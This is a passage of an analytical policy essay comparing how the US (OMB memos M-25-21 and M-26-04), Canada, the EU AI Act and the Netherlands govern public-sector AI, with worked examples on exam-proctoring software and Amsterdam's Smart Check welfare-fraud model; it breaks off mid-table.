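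Another criticism is that the Directive is an internal policy, which the Treasury Board can amend without going to Parliament. In May 2026, the law professor Ignacio Cofone responded to the Secretariat's review of the Privacy Act, the law on how federal institutions handle personal information. The Secretariat had put forward 23 proposals for modernising the Act. In *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI*, Cofone (2026) argues that amending individual provisions won't be enough, partly because the Act doesn't cover the outside designers of some of the algorithmic systems at issue, and calls for reorganising the whole Act. Cofone also warns that if Parliament reformed the privacy law for companies alone, businesses would face stricter rules than the government applies to itself, including on automated decisions.

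## United States rules for high-impact federal AI

In the United States, each federal agency decides whether a particular use of AI is "high-impact", rather than scoring its systems as Canada does. If a use is high-impact, the agency must follow seven practices or stop using the AI. These rules come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace the Biden administration's M-24-10 and gave agencies a year to put the practices in place.

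Unlike Canada's Directive, OMB's rules require agencies to stop using high-impact AI when they have skipped a required practice. Poor performance does not trigger this duty. OMB does tell agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but it lets each agency decide what level is appropriate. An agency can therefore keep using a mediocre tool if it has completed the required practices, but must stop using any tool that lacks an impact assessment, even if it works very well.

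### Which uses count

AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The full definition covers effects on civil rights and privacy, access to programmes such as housing, credit and employment, access to critical government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets. An agency has to judge both how much the decision matters and how much it depends on the AI's output, and most of the arguments since have been about the second question.

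*Memo 25-21* (2025), archived online by AGORA, lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes are high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, deciding on loans and benefits, detecting fraud against government services, and hiring or firing federal employees. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to its Chief AI Officer why the use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. The agency must publish a summary of each such decision, but it has to give OMB the written explanation only if OMB asks.

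The federal rules don't cover national security systems or software that only follows rules written by people. The faulty Universal Credit formula would probably be exempt because it only followed such rules, whatever harm it did. The minimum practices don't apply to intelligence agencies or to small, short pilots that the Chief AI Officer has certified. These pilots should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible.

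The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risk overall or be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI adoption in the agency, which seems awkward to combine with the power to grant waivers.

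### The seven practices

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Run tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" and plan for risks | The outcomes, the sample and the result that is good enough |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and effects on rights | The metrics, or whether to use any |
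| Monitoring | Test and review the system periodically, "where feasible" | How often, and what change calls for action |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the AI | The content and frequency |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe when practicable | What is suitable |
| Appeals | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | When it is appropriate |
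| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, "where appropriate" | How to use the comments |

The testing clause comes closest to requiring agencies to check whether the system achieves its goal. A tool that does well on a supplier's tidy sample may do badly on scanned forms with missing pages, so an agency that tests only on the tidy sample has not tested for real-world outcomes. If the supplier won't share its model, the agency can send the system questions and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and collect the results. The second method lets the supplier see the test data. OMB's procurement advice recommends checking that suppliers don't train their systems on the test data, but this check is not one of the seven practices.

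The agency's impact assessment must support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis" and compare it with existing agency processes. The comparison is valuable because it requires some account of a baseline. The word "or" weakens the evidence requirement, since an agency can meet it without giving any numbers.

Suppose a lending agency buys a tool to flag fraudulent loan applications. It predicts that the tool will cut the average review from 10 days to 7, and testing confirms this. But the share of honest applicants whose loans the agency wrongly holds up rises from 4% to 9%. If the agency chose speed as its metric, it has demonstrated the expected benefit. The rest of the assessment should reveal the increase in wrongly held loans, but the rules set no limit on how many are acceptable.

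Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must then review the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official has to sign. An inspector who later finds the 9% can then at least see who thought it acceptable. However, the reviewer can't block the launch, and the official can accept any risk. OMB wants agencies to place the authority to accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level", whereas in Canada a riskier system needs a more senior official's signature.

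*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) explains why the rules are mostly about process. Agencies use AI for purposes as different as spotting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide. OMB's one technical office could not judge thousands of uses on their merits, but it can check whether an agency has carried out a test. That is a good reason for not setting one accuracy standard for the whole government, but a weaker one for not making each agency write down its own pass mark before testing, since OMB could check that just as easily.

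### What changed from M-24-10

Friedler, a computer scientist, worked in the Biden White House and contributed to M-24-10. She and Selbst nevertheless find more continuity than change. The list of minimum practices and the duty to stop both remain. The differences are in the wording, and several affect what an agency has to measure.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
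| Expected benefit | "Quantifiable measures of positive outcomes", with qualitative analysis where numbers were not feasible | "Specific metrics or qualitative analysis" |
| Comparison | In a qualitative analysis, show that AI suits the task better than alternatives | Assess the impact against existing processes |
| Unequal effects | Mitigate disparities that cause unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that "decrease equity" | Look for adverse effects, including possible breaches of civil rights law, and apply "appropriate mitigations" |
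| People affected | Notify those harmed and keep options to opt out | No general duty to do either |

The words "equity" and "bias" do not appear in the new memorandum, M-25-21. Agencies must still describe planned measures against unlawful discrimination in the impact assessment, but the test is now closer to whether a disparity is illegal. If the loan tool wrongly holds up 4% of honest applicants in one ethnic group and 9% in another, M-24-10 would have given the agency a reason to act on the gap whether or not it was illegal, while under M-25-21 an official could argue that the gap breaks no law and so needs no mitigation.

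Agencies may still measure gaps between groups, but the administration's view of the law gives them less reason to set a limit on those gaps. A 2025 executive order declared that liability for "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another, violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst call this an incorrect statement of current law. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the government's long-standing guidelines on employee selection were unlawful because they encouraged race-conscious decisions. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules.

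The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had earlier recommended that OMB issue the AI guidance that federal law requires, including best practices for addressing discriminatory impact on legally protected groups. M-25-21's general instruction to apply appropriate mitigations gives agencies little help in addressing such impact.

Some of the cuts may not have changed policy. M-25-21 is about a third shorter than M-24-10, and Friedler and Selbst concede that some of the lost detail was explanation agencies no longer needed. Officials gave practical reasons for the rewrite. In a White House (2025) statement, Greg Barbaccia of OMB blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Merging the two categories probably helped. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group that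 has criticised other parts of the policy, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that agencies would find a single determination significantly easier.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

When the year was up, reporters asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. The replies and the agencies' public lists of AI uses, called inventories, appear in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

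| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the nine compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Had one high-impact use, with monitoring protocols unfinished and the independent review incomplete |
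| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels |
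| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do, and its 90 completed entries include systems that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department's four withdrawals are the best evidence that the duty to stop can affect which systems agencies run. The completed entries are weaker evidence because they show that the department reports having tested a system, but not results such as how many cancers it misses.

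Read literally, M-25-21 required the EPA either to switch off its deployed system on 3 April or to waive the missing practices. The EPA told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its uses and would take "any necessary corrective actions". OMB can raise such cases in its periodic accountability reviews, but the memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline and keeps using its system.

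The Department of Homeland Security's silence may matter most to the public, because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, didn't accept that as an excuse because "people knew this deadline was coming up". Agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

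Waivers were rare. In one of the few found, the Department of Energy's Chief AI Officer waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had also labelled the tool as not high-impact, in which case it did not need a waiver. This entry suggests at least some confusion about the rules.

### Corrected labels or avoided rules

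An agency can avoid the seven practices more easily by deciding that a use is not high-impact than by requesting a waiver. The 2025 government-wide inventory lists about 3,600 uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies classified 12% of them as high-impact, compared with roughly 16% classified as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, even though they were on the list of uses presumed to be.

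The share of uses under the strictest rules fell from 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, but their number rose, from about 340 of roughly 2,133 to about 430 of 3,600. NASA also went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, and only one of its uses is high-impact. Leaving NASA out raises the 2025 share to between 13% and 14%. With NASA included, counting the 110 reclassified uses as high-impact again would raise the share to about 15%, so reclassification could account for much of the fall. But agencies also applied different definitions in the two years, and the totals cannot show whether a use was reclassified to correct its label or to avoid the rules.

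Some labels were surely too broad. The Department of Energy's two reclassified uses were Microsoft Copilot products, general office assistants that employees might use to draft an email or summarise a meeting. Requiring an appeals process for them would achieve little unless staff began to use them for decisions about people. The same may be true of a records management system like the EPA's.

OPM thinks agencies have been too cautious. Its blog post *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* complains that federal hiring takes 87 days on average and that a misreading of the high-impact standard has held back AI tools that could shorten it. OPM issued formal guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, in August 2026. Hiring is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but OPM argues that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently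 reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, because the justification then comes from the official's own review.

On this reading, an agency can use AI to screen résumés, recommend rejecting applicants and rank candidates without following the seven practices, as long as officials do the review. For ranking, an official must be able to trace each score to the approved scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. OPM says that if officials merely ratify what the AI produces, the use is high-impact "notwithstanding the nominal review step". OPM developed these views in consultation with OMB, but they are not OMB's official determinations.

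Critics think the "principal basis" test excludes too many uses of AI. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries's "most striking example" was applicant evaluation, where a summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets the job. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories at Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be clearer, but it would also cover many trivial tools.

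OPM's test is reasonable in principle, but a heavy workload weakens it. An official who spends 10 minutes reading each of 400 applications would need about 67 hours. If AI summaries cut the time to 2 minutes each, the official would need about 13 hours, but most of the saving would come from not reading the applications, and the exemption was justified because the official would read them. Summaries that point to the right page could save some time without replacing that reading, though probably not 54 hours.

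Agencies may also lack the people to keep a human in the loop. In October 2026, a technology official at the Agriculture Department called doing so "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If a hiring office is in that position, its tools are high-impact by OPM's own reasoning. An agency could test for this by having officials decide a random sample of files without the AI's output, then comparing those decisions with the ones made on the same files with it. OPM asks for sampling and quality checks on résumé screening, but doesn't say how much disagreement would be too much.

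The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, is the clearest case for the suspicious reading. It had reported no high-impact uses by the April deadline. In September 2026 its inspector general examined a pilot that used AI to look for fraud in pandemic loans. Loans and fraud detection are both on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The inspector general believed the pilot met the definition, but managers said it did not, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", according to the advisory quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot was missing from the SBA's inventory, and the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. It agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create such a process.

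As a pilot, the system might have been exempt from the seven practices anyway, but only if the Chief AI Officer had certified it and someone was tracking it. The SBA's record-keeping makes that hard to assume. GAO found in May 2026 that the agency had published its first inventory only that March, and that officials could not determine why it had not published earlier ones. Yet the SBA had used a machine-learning tool against loan fraud since 2021, and an internal 2024 list included 21 uses, as FedScoop reported.

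Both readings are right about some agencies. The new label is probably correct for an office assistant. But when a tool flags a borrower as a possible fraudster or recommends rejecting an applicant, the agency should have to produce evidence that officials decide for themselves. At present, one of its officials only has to give another a written explanation.

### Truth and neutrality as contract terms

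At 11 federal agencies that GAO reviewed, reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses roughly doubled. On 11 December 2025, OMB added separate rules for buying large language models, the systems behind chatbots. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

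M-26-04 has two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means the model is nonpartisan and does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

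Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write compliance with these principles into their procurement policies. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document (a model, system or data card), guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency may ask for more, including the hidden instructions that steer the model, the content it filters out, any changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. It should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output).

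The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* overstates the requirement a little. Bias test results are in the optional tier, so an agency could buy a language model without seeing them.

The consequence of a breach is more definite than in most AI rules. OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment" so that they can terminate a contract for default. But termination is meant for vendors that refuse to correct an identified breach. A model that gives slanted answers does not automatically fail, and M-26-04 sets no level of slant that counts as a breach.

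### How an agency could test for neutrality

Factual accuracy is the easier of the two to test. An agency can ask questions with known answers and count the errors. It can also ask questions that nobody can answer from the available evidence and count how often the model guesses instead of expressing uncertainty. M-26-04 mentions benchmark scores for both straightforward and ambiguous questions as evidence an agency might request.

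To test neutrality, it suggests pairs of prompts that differ only in political direction. An agency might write 100 pairs, such as one request for the best case for a higher minimum wage and another for the best case against it. If the model refused or lectured the user on 4 of the left-leaning requests and 19 of the right-leaning ones, the gap would be 15 percentage points, and the model would fail a test that allowed a gap of at most 5. Graders with different politics could also score the quality of each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

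This only works for questions on which both sides deserve equal treatment. If a model is asked to argue that the Moon landings happened, and then that they were faked, truth-seeking requires it not to treat the two claims as equally sound. Someone must therefore sort the questions into matters of fact and matters of opinion before the test begins, and people with different politics will sort some of them differently. Neutrality, like fairness, is a contested construct, and a score on 100 pairs partly reflects who chose the pairs.

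Testing a model's answers also can't establish what its developer intended. A model may lean one way because of its training text, even if no one built in a judgement. The model's hidden instructions would be better evidence of intent, but the agency would have to ask for them.

There is a good case for such a rule. A citizen who asks a government chatbot about tax or vaccines should not get a party line, whichever party is in office, and the government's purchasing power lets it obtain documents that the public can't. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for safeguards on government AI, welcomes both principles. However, Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects to how OMB has put them into practice.

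Her main complaint is that vendors evaluate themselves. OMB doesn't set a minimum level of detail for the summary cards or require an independent test of the results, although its general procurement rules for AI do require independent evaluation. Vendors can also tune a model to do well on a familiar benchmark, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. An agency could reduce that risk by writing its own prompt pairs and keeping them secret.

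Hickok is less persuasive when she argues that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is true, because an agency can count a model's wrong answers without settling how it arrives at them. She also objects that complaints about bad answers mostly go to the vendor, which has an obvious interest in playing them down. M-26-04 partly deals with this by requiring agencies to set up a reporting process for their staff, but it doesn't require one for the public.

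Her most serious evidence is about enforcement. A coalition that included her organisation warned OMB that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, broke the executive order. The coalition cited Grok's output about a "white genocide" in South Africa and its doubts about the Holocaust's death toll. A White House official had told the Senate that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". But Hickok writes that by March 2026 the administration had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok.

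Agencies can easily delay applying M-26-04 to existing contracts. They should amend these contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend them. For example, xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, so an agency that found an earlier amendment impracticable could wait until early 2027. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

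## Fundamental-rights assessments in the European Union and the Netherlands

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists the uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including some in education, hiring, public benefits, policing and migration. The provider, usually the company selling the system, can document why a listed system poses no significant risk, whereas in the United States an agency can argue that its own use of a listed system isn't high-impact.

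Article 27 of the Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's possible effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, before they first use it. Officials will have to describe the risks and safeguards, but they can do so without deciding whether the system is worth having. Since 2021, Dutch public bodies have had a more thorough method, in which a team debates that question and may conclude that the system should not exist.

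### What Article 27 requires

The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt. The amended article, available in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lists six things an assessment must contain. The table applies them to an invented public university that wants software to watch students through their webcams during remote exams and flag possible cheating. This use is on the high-risk list.

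| Required content | What the university might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The software flags recordings and sends them to the exam board |
| Period and frequency of use | 2,000 exam sittings a term |
| People likely to be affected | Students, and anyone at home who walks past the camera |
| Specific risks of harm to them | False accusations; poorer detection of darker faces |
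| Human oversight | A trained employee watches every flagged recording |
| Measures if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | The exam board can suspend the software and hears appeals |

The university could fill in all six rows truthfully for a terrible system, because it doesn't have to explain why an exam hall wouldn't be adequate or say how many false accusations would be too many.

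The university must send the completed assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but it does not have to wait for approval under Article 27. National bodies that enforce equality or privacy law can get documents from that regulator when their own work requires it. The university must update the assessment if it considers that any of the six items has changed. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

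The European Commission published a draft of the official template on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The draft has questions that follow the six items, and an explanatory notice on who must complete it and when. Organisations had until 4 December to volunteer to test it on one of their own systems. Organisations will have to use the final version, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A standard form will make assessments easier to compare, but probably also easier to complete without much thought. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), from the non-profit law centre ECNL, calls the temptation to reduce the duty to a checklist "strong and inherently dangerous".

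The duty applies from 2 December 2027. European Union legislators postponed it from 2 August 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. For systems already on the market or in use by December 2027, public bodies have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. A university that started using exam software in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without an assessment. The grace period seems to depend on when the product entered the market rather than when the buyer acquired it, so a university that bought an unchanged older product in 2028 might also qualify.

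### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

When the university describes the risks, it must take account of the information the provider supplies. This includes the system's accuracy level and metrics, which Article 15 requires the provider to declare in the instructions for use. The same article requires providers to design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The Act sets no numerical level, and the 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

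The provider's choice of metric can make a weak system look strong. Suppose 40 of the university's 2,000 sittings involve cheating, and the software flags 30 of them along with 100 honest ones. The provider could declare 94.5% accuracy, but a student accused of cheating would want to know that only 23% of the flags are right.

Harmonised standards, which are European technical specifications, could narrow the provider's choice. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. But legislators were still complaining in July 2026 that the standards were late. ISO/IEC TS 4213, an international specification from 2022, covers methods for measuring how well software classifies things but does not set the score that a particular system needs. The European standards probably won't set scores either, because no single error rate could suit both exam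 software and border checks. A public buyer that wants a particular error rate should put it in the contract.

The 2026 amendments make fairness easier to measure. Organisations that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they meet conditions on security and deletion. The university could use this power to compare false flags between ethnic groups, but the amendments do not require it to do so.

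### Purpose, data and output in the Dutch assessment

Utrecht University developed the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) for the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations. The ministry's *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) is the English version of the original. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) shortens the assessment after feedback from users and marks the questions that correspond to Article 27 of the AI Act. It also covers simpler algorithms that affect people but fall outside the Act.

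Gerards and colleagues recommend a group of four to seven people, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, who meet in person with a moderator. They suggest three meetings totalling about five hours, with legal research before the last. The group then advises the responsible official or politician, who decides whether to use the system and whether to accept the remaining risks.

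The group starts with the system's purpose. It records the problem, the main goal, up to six public values the system might serve and up to six it might damage. It checks the legal basis and whether the AI Act bans the system. The Act would ban the exam software, for example, if it inferred students' emotions from their faces. The group also names the person with final responsibility and describes how to stop using the system if it is no longer wanted.

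The next part covers the data and the algorithm. The group considers whether the training data represent the people the system will be used on, what assumptions are in the data, and what happens when the system is wrong. It must also choose the main metric and explain what score would be good enough. Amsterdam had to decide what was good enough using real figures in its Smart Check pilot, which tested fairness in welfare screening.

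The group then considers what staff will do with the output, whether they can depart from it, and how students could report a problem. It also considers the risk that someone will later use the system for another purpose, a form of goal drift. Finally, it decides what would count as success and when to check.

These answers contain nearly everything needed for an acceptance criterion, but they are spread over three parts and the university isn't required to connect them. It could combine them into a rule that the exam board switches the software off if fewer than half the flags in the first term are right. But it could also move on to the next question after writing only that quality is good enough when "staff find the flags useful".

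### Privacy in the exam example

The rights test begins with a brainstorm about which rights the system might affect, which the lawyer then researches. If a statute or court judgment already settles the matter, the group applies it and skips the more open questions. Poor detection of darker faces, for example, could fall under equal-treatment law. If the lawyer finds nothing that settles whether the university may film students at home while its exam halls are open, the group continues the test for the right to privacy.

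The group judges the seriousness of an intrusion by how close the threatened part of the right is to basic values such as autonomy and dignity, and by how much of it would remain. Privacy at home is close to those values, but the recordings last two hours and the university deletes them after 30 days. Gerards and colleagues suggest that a limited intrusion on a very important right will often be "medium" on a scale of light, medium and serious.

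**Effectiveness.** The university's goal is to let students take exams at home without making grades less trustworthy. The software catches 30 of 40 cheats but also exposes 100 honest students to an investigation. The group should expect a very effective system if the intrusion is serious, but a small improvement may be enough if it is light. The group decides the result is good enough for a medium intrusion. Otherwise, its instructions would have required it to stop and go "back to the drawing board".

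**Necessity.** The group looks for less intrusive ways to reach the same goal. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 sittings could take place in a hall, and the other 100 involve students who are too ill to travel or are caring for relatives. The university could limit the software to those 100. At the same rates, they would include two cheats. The software would catch one or two of them and wrongly flag about five honest students. But an invigilator could supervise these students by video call, without AI. The group concludes that the software is unnecessary and ends the assessment.

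**Proportionality.** If the university had no invigilators to spare, the group would go on to the final step. It would weigh access to exams for 100 students who could not otherwise take them against the filming of their homes, about five false flags a term, and any risk that the safeguards don't remove, such as a leaked recording. Gerards and colleagues concede that nobody can make this comparison entirely rationally, since there is no objective way to weigh interests as different as efficiency and privacy.

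The university counts all 30 cheats the software catches in the effectiveness step, but in the necessity step it counts only how many more the software catches than the best alternative would, which might be very few. Article 27 does not require this comparison.

### Fifteen pilots

The main evidence on how Dutch public bodies use the assessment comes from 15 pilots of the original version, most in 2023. Eight were in municipalities, including two in The Hague. The others included pilots at the tax administration, the military police, the education inspectorate and two provinces. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that initially sceptical participants were "always positively surprised" afterwards, often because they had heard how colleagues in other jobs saw the same system.

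The participants also found the process slow at times and some questions irrelevant, and they struggled to bring together everyone they needed. Some organisations could not tell whether their technology involved an algorithm or affected fundamental rights. Others did not know when an answer was sufficient, which is a serious weakness if anyone wants to use the result as a test. Straatman and colleagues, however, say that organisations must use the assessment to discuss ethics and make informed choices, not as a "review tool".

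The praise deserves some caution. All the organisations had volunteered. The ministry first invited only municipalities, but too few applied, so it opened the pilots to other bodies. Staff from Utrecht University, which designed the tool, guided about half of the pilots, and Muis helped to write both the tool and the evaluation. The project aimed to promote the assessment and collect feedback on it, so the findings are mostly about what participants thought of the process and are weak evidence that assessed systems treat people better. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (Muis, Kamphorst and Straatman, 2025) also discusses 15 assessments, almost certainly the same ones, so it adds little independent support.

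Use of the assessment may no longer be purely voluntary. After pressure from parliament, the Dutch cabinet said that all new high-risk AI and algorithms developed by the government must undergo a human rights assessment. Dialogic, the consultancy that helped to write the new version, states in *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026) that organisations can use it to meet the Article 27 duty. They will still have to put the results into the Commission's template once that is final.

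### Arguments instead of points

Two Canadian departments that give the same answers on the scored questionnaire will get the same impact level, but two Dutch teams could agree on every fact about the exam software and still give opposite advice. One team might note that students cannot refuse the camera without failing the course, call the intrusion serious, and reject the software at the effectiveness step. Another might call the intrusion light because most students prefer to take exams at home, and approve the software for all 2,000 sittings.

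This disagreement depends largely on the rating of seriousness, which sets the standard for the later steps. A team that chooses "light" can accept a less effective system and spend less time looking for alternatives. A team that badly wants the software therefore has a reason to choose "light", much as a Canadian department has a reason to understate its risks.

Still, a system can fail the Dutch assessment but not Canada's. A team can stop at two points because the system isn't effective enough or isn't needed. The team also has to write down its reasons. A city councillor who disagrees that filming a bedroom is a light intrusion can dispute the written reason, but would find it much harder to dispute a total of 45%. A score's consistency is also less valuable if the score combines harm to people with the difficulty of supervising the software, as Canada's does.

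Some methods grade the effects on each right without combining the grades. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a law professor's guidance note for EU-funded researchers that is not official EU guidance, describes one such method. It uses four levels of likelihood and four of severity for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights, according to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. This prevents a small effect on free speech from offsetting a severe one on privacy, which is also the purpose of a minimum score. Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. Such grades make it easier to see where two teams disagree,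 though someone still has to judge what counts as severe.

Dutch agencies could measure how much assessors disagree by giving the same file to two teams working independently, the reliability check that Jacobs and Wallach recommend for any measure. This would take about five more hours of meetings and some legal work, so it would make sense mainly for systems that could do serious harm. If the teams disagreed, the responsible politician would at least know that the facts had not settled the matter. Outside auditors, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit, should check whether the agency then kept the promises in its assessment.

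## Amsterdam's test of fairness in welfare screening

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Dutch officials had reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of families claiming childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

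Amsterdam tried to avoid a repeat by choosing a formula for fairness and testing its welfare screening model against it. It also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they automate a task. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applicants, got poor results and stopped. Much of the evidence comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical account by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them totals, which they had to take largely on trust.

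### Four goals and a label

The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it did investigate, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers. Its broader purpose, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), was more to keep vulnerable people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much benefit has to pay it back. Officials projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. But none of the four goals measures debt, and a model could find many errors that would never have led to debt.

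Under the existing process, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*. Smart Check would eventually replace the caseworker's first reading, but investigators would still carry out the investigations and an official would still decide on the benefit.

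For Smart Check, the city used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual features. The model used 15 features, including whether someone had received benefits before, the value of their assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model turned the features into a risk score and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

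City staff trained a model on 3,400 past investigations to predict which applications were "investigation-worthy". This label is an unreliable proxy for a serious error in an application. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Investigators may also have been readier to find fault with some groups than with others, in which case the model would learn the same bias. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, similarly warns that if a fraud model's label doesn't separate fraud from mistakes, people whose first language isn't Dutch may score as riskier because they misread forms more often.

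The investigated files also differed greatly from the applications the model would screen. Investigators had labelled more than half of the files investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

### One model, four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports published confusion matrices, which count right and wrong flags, for the city's first model. The figures below are scaled to 1,000 people in each group and rounded.

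| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Investigation-worthy but missed | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly left alone | 393 | 226 |

There are several ways to turn these counts into a measure of fairness. Each compares a percentage between the two groups and treats the model as fair if the percentages are equal.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
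|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
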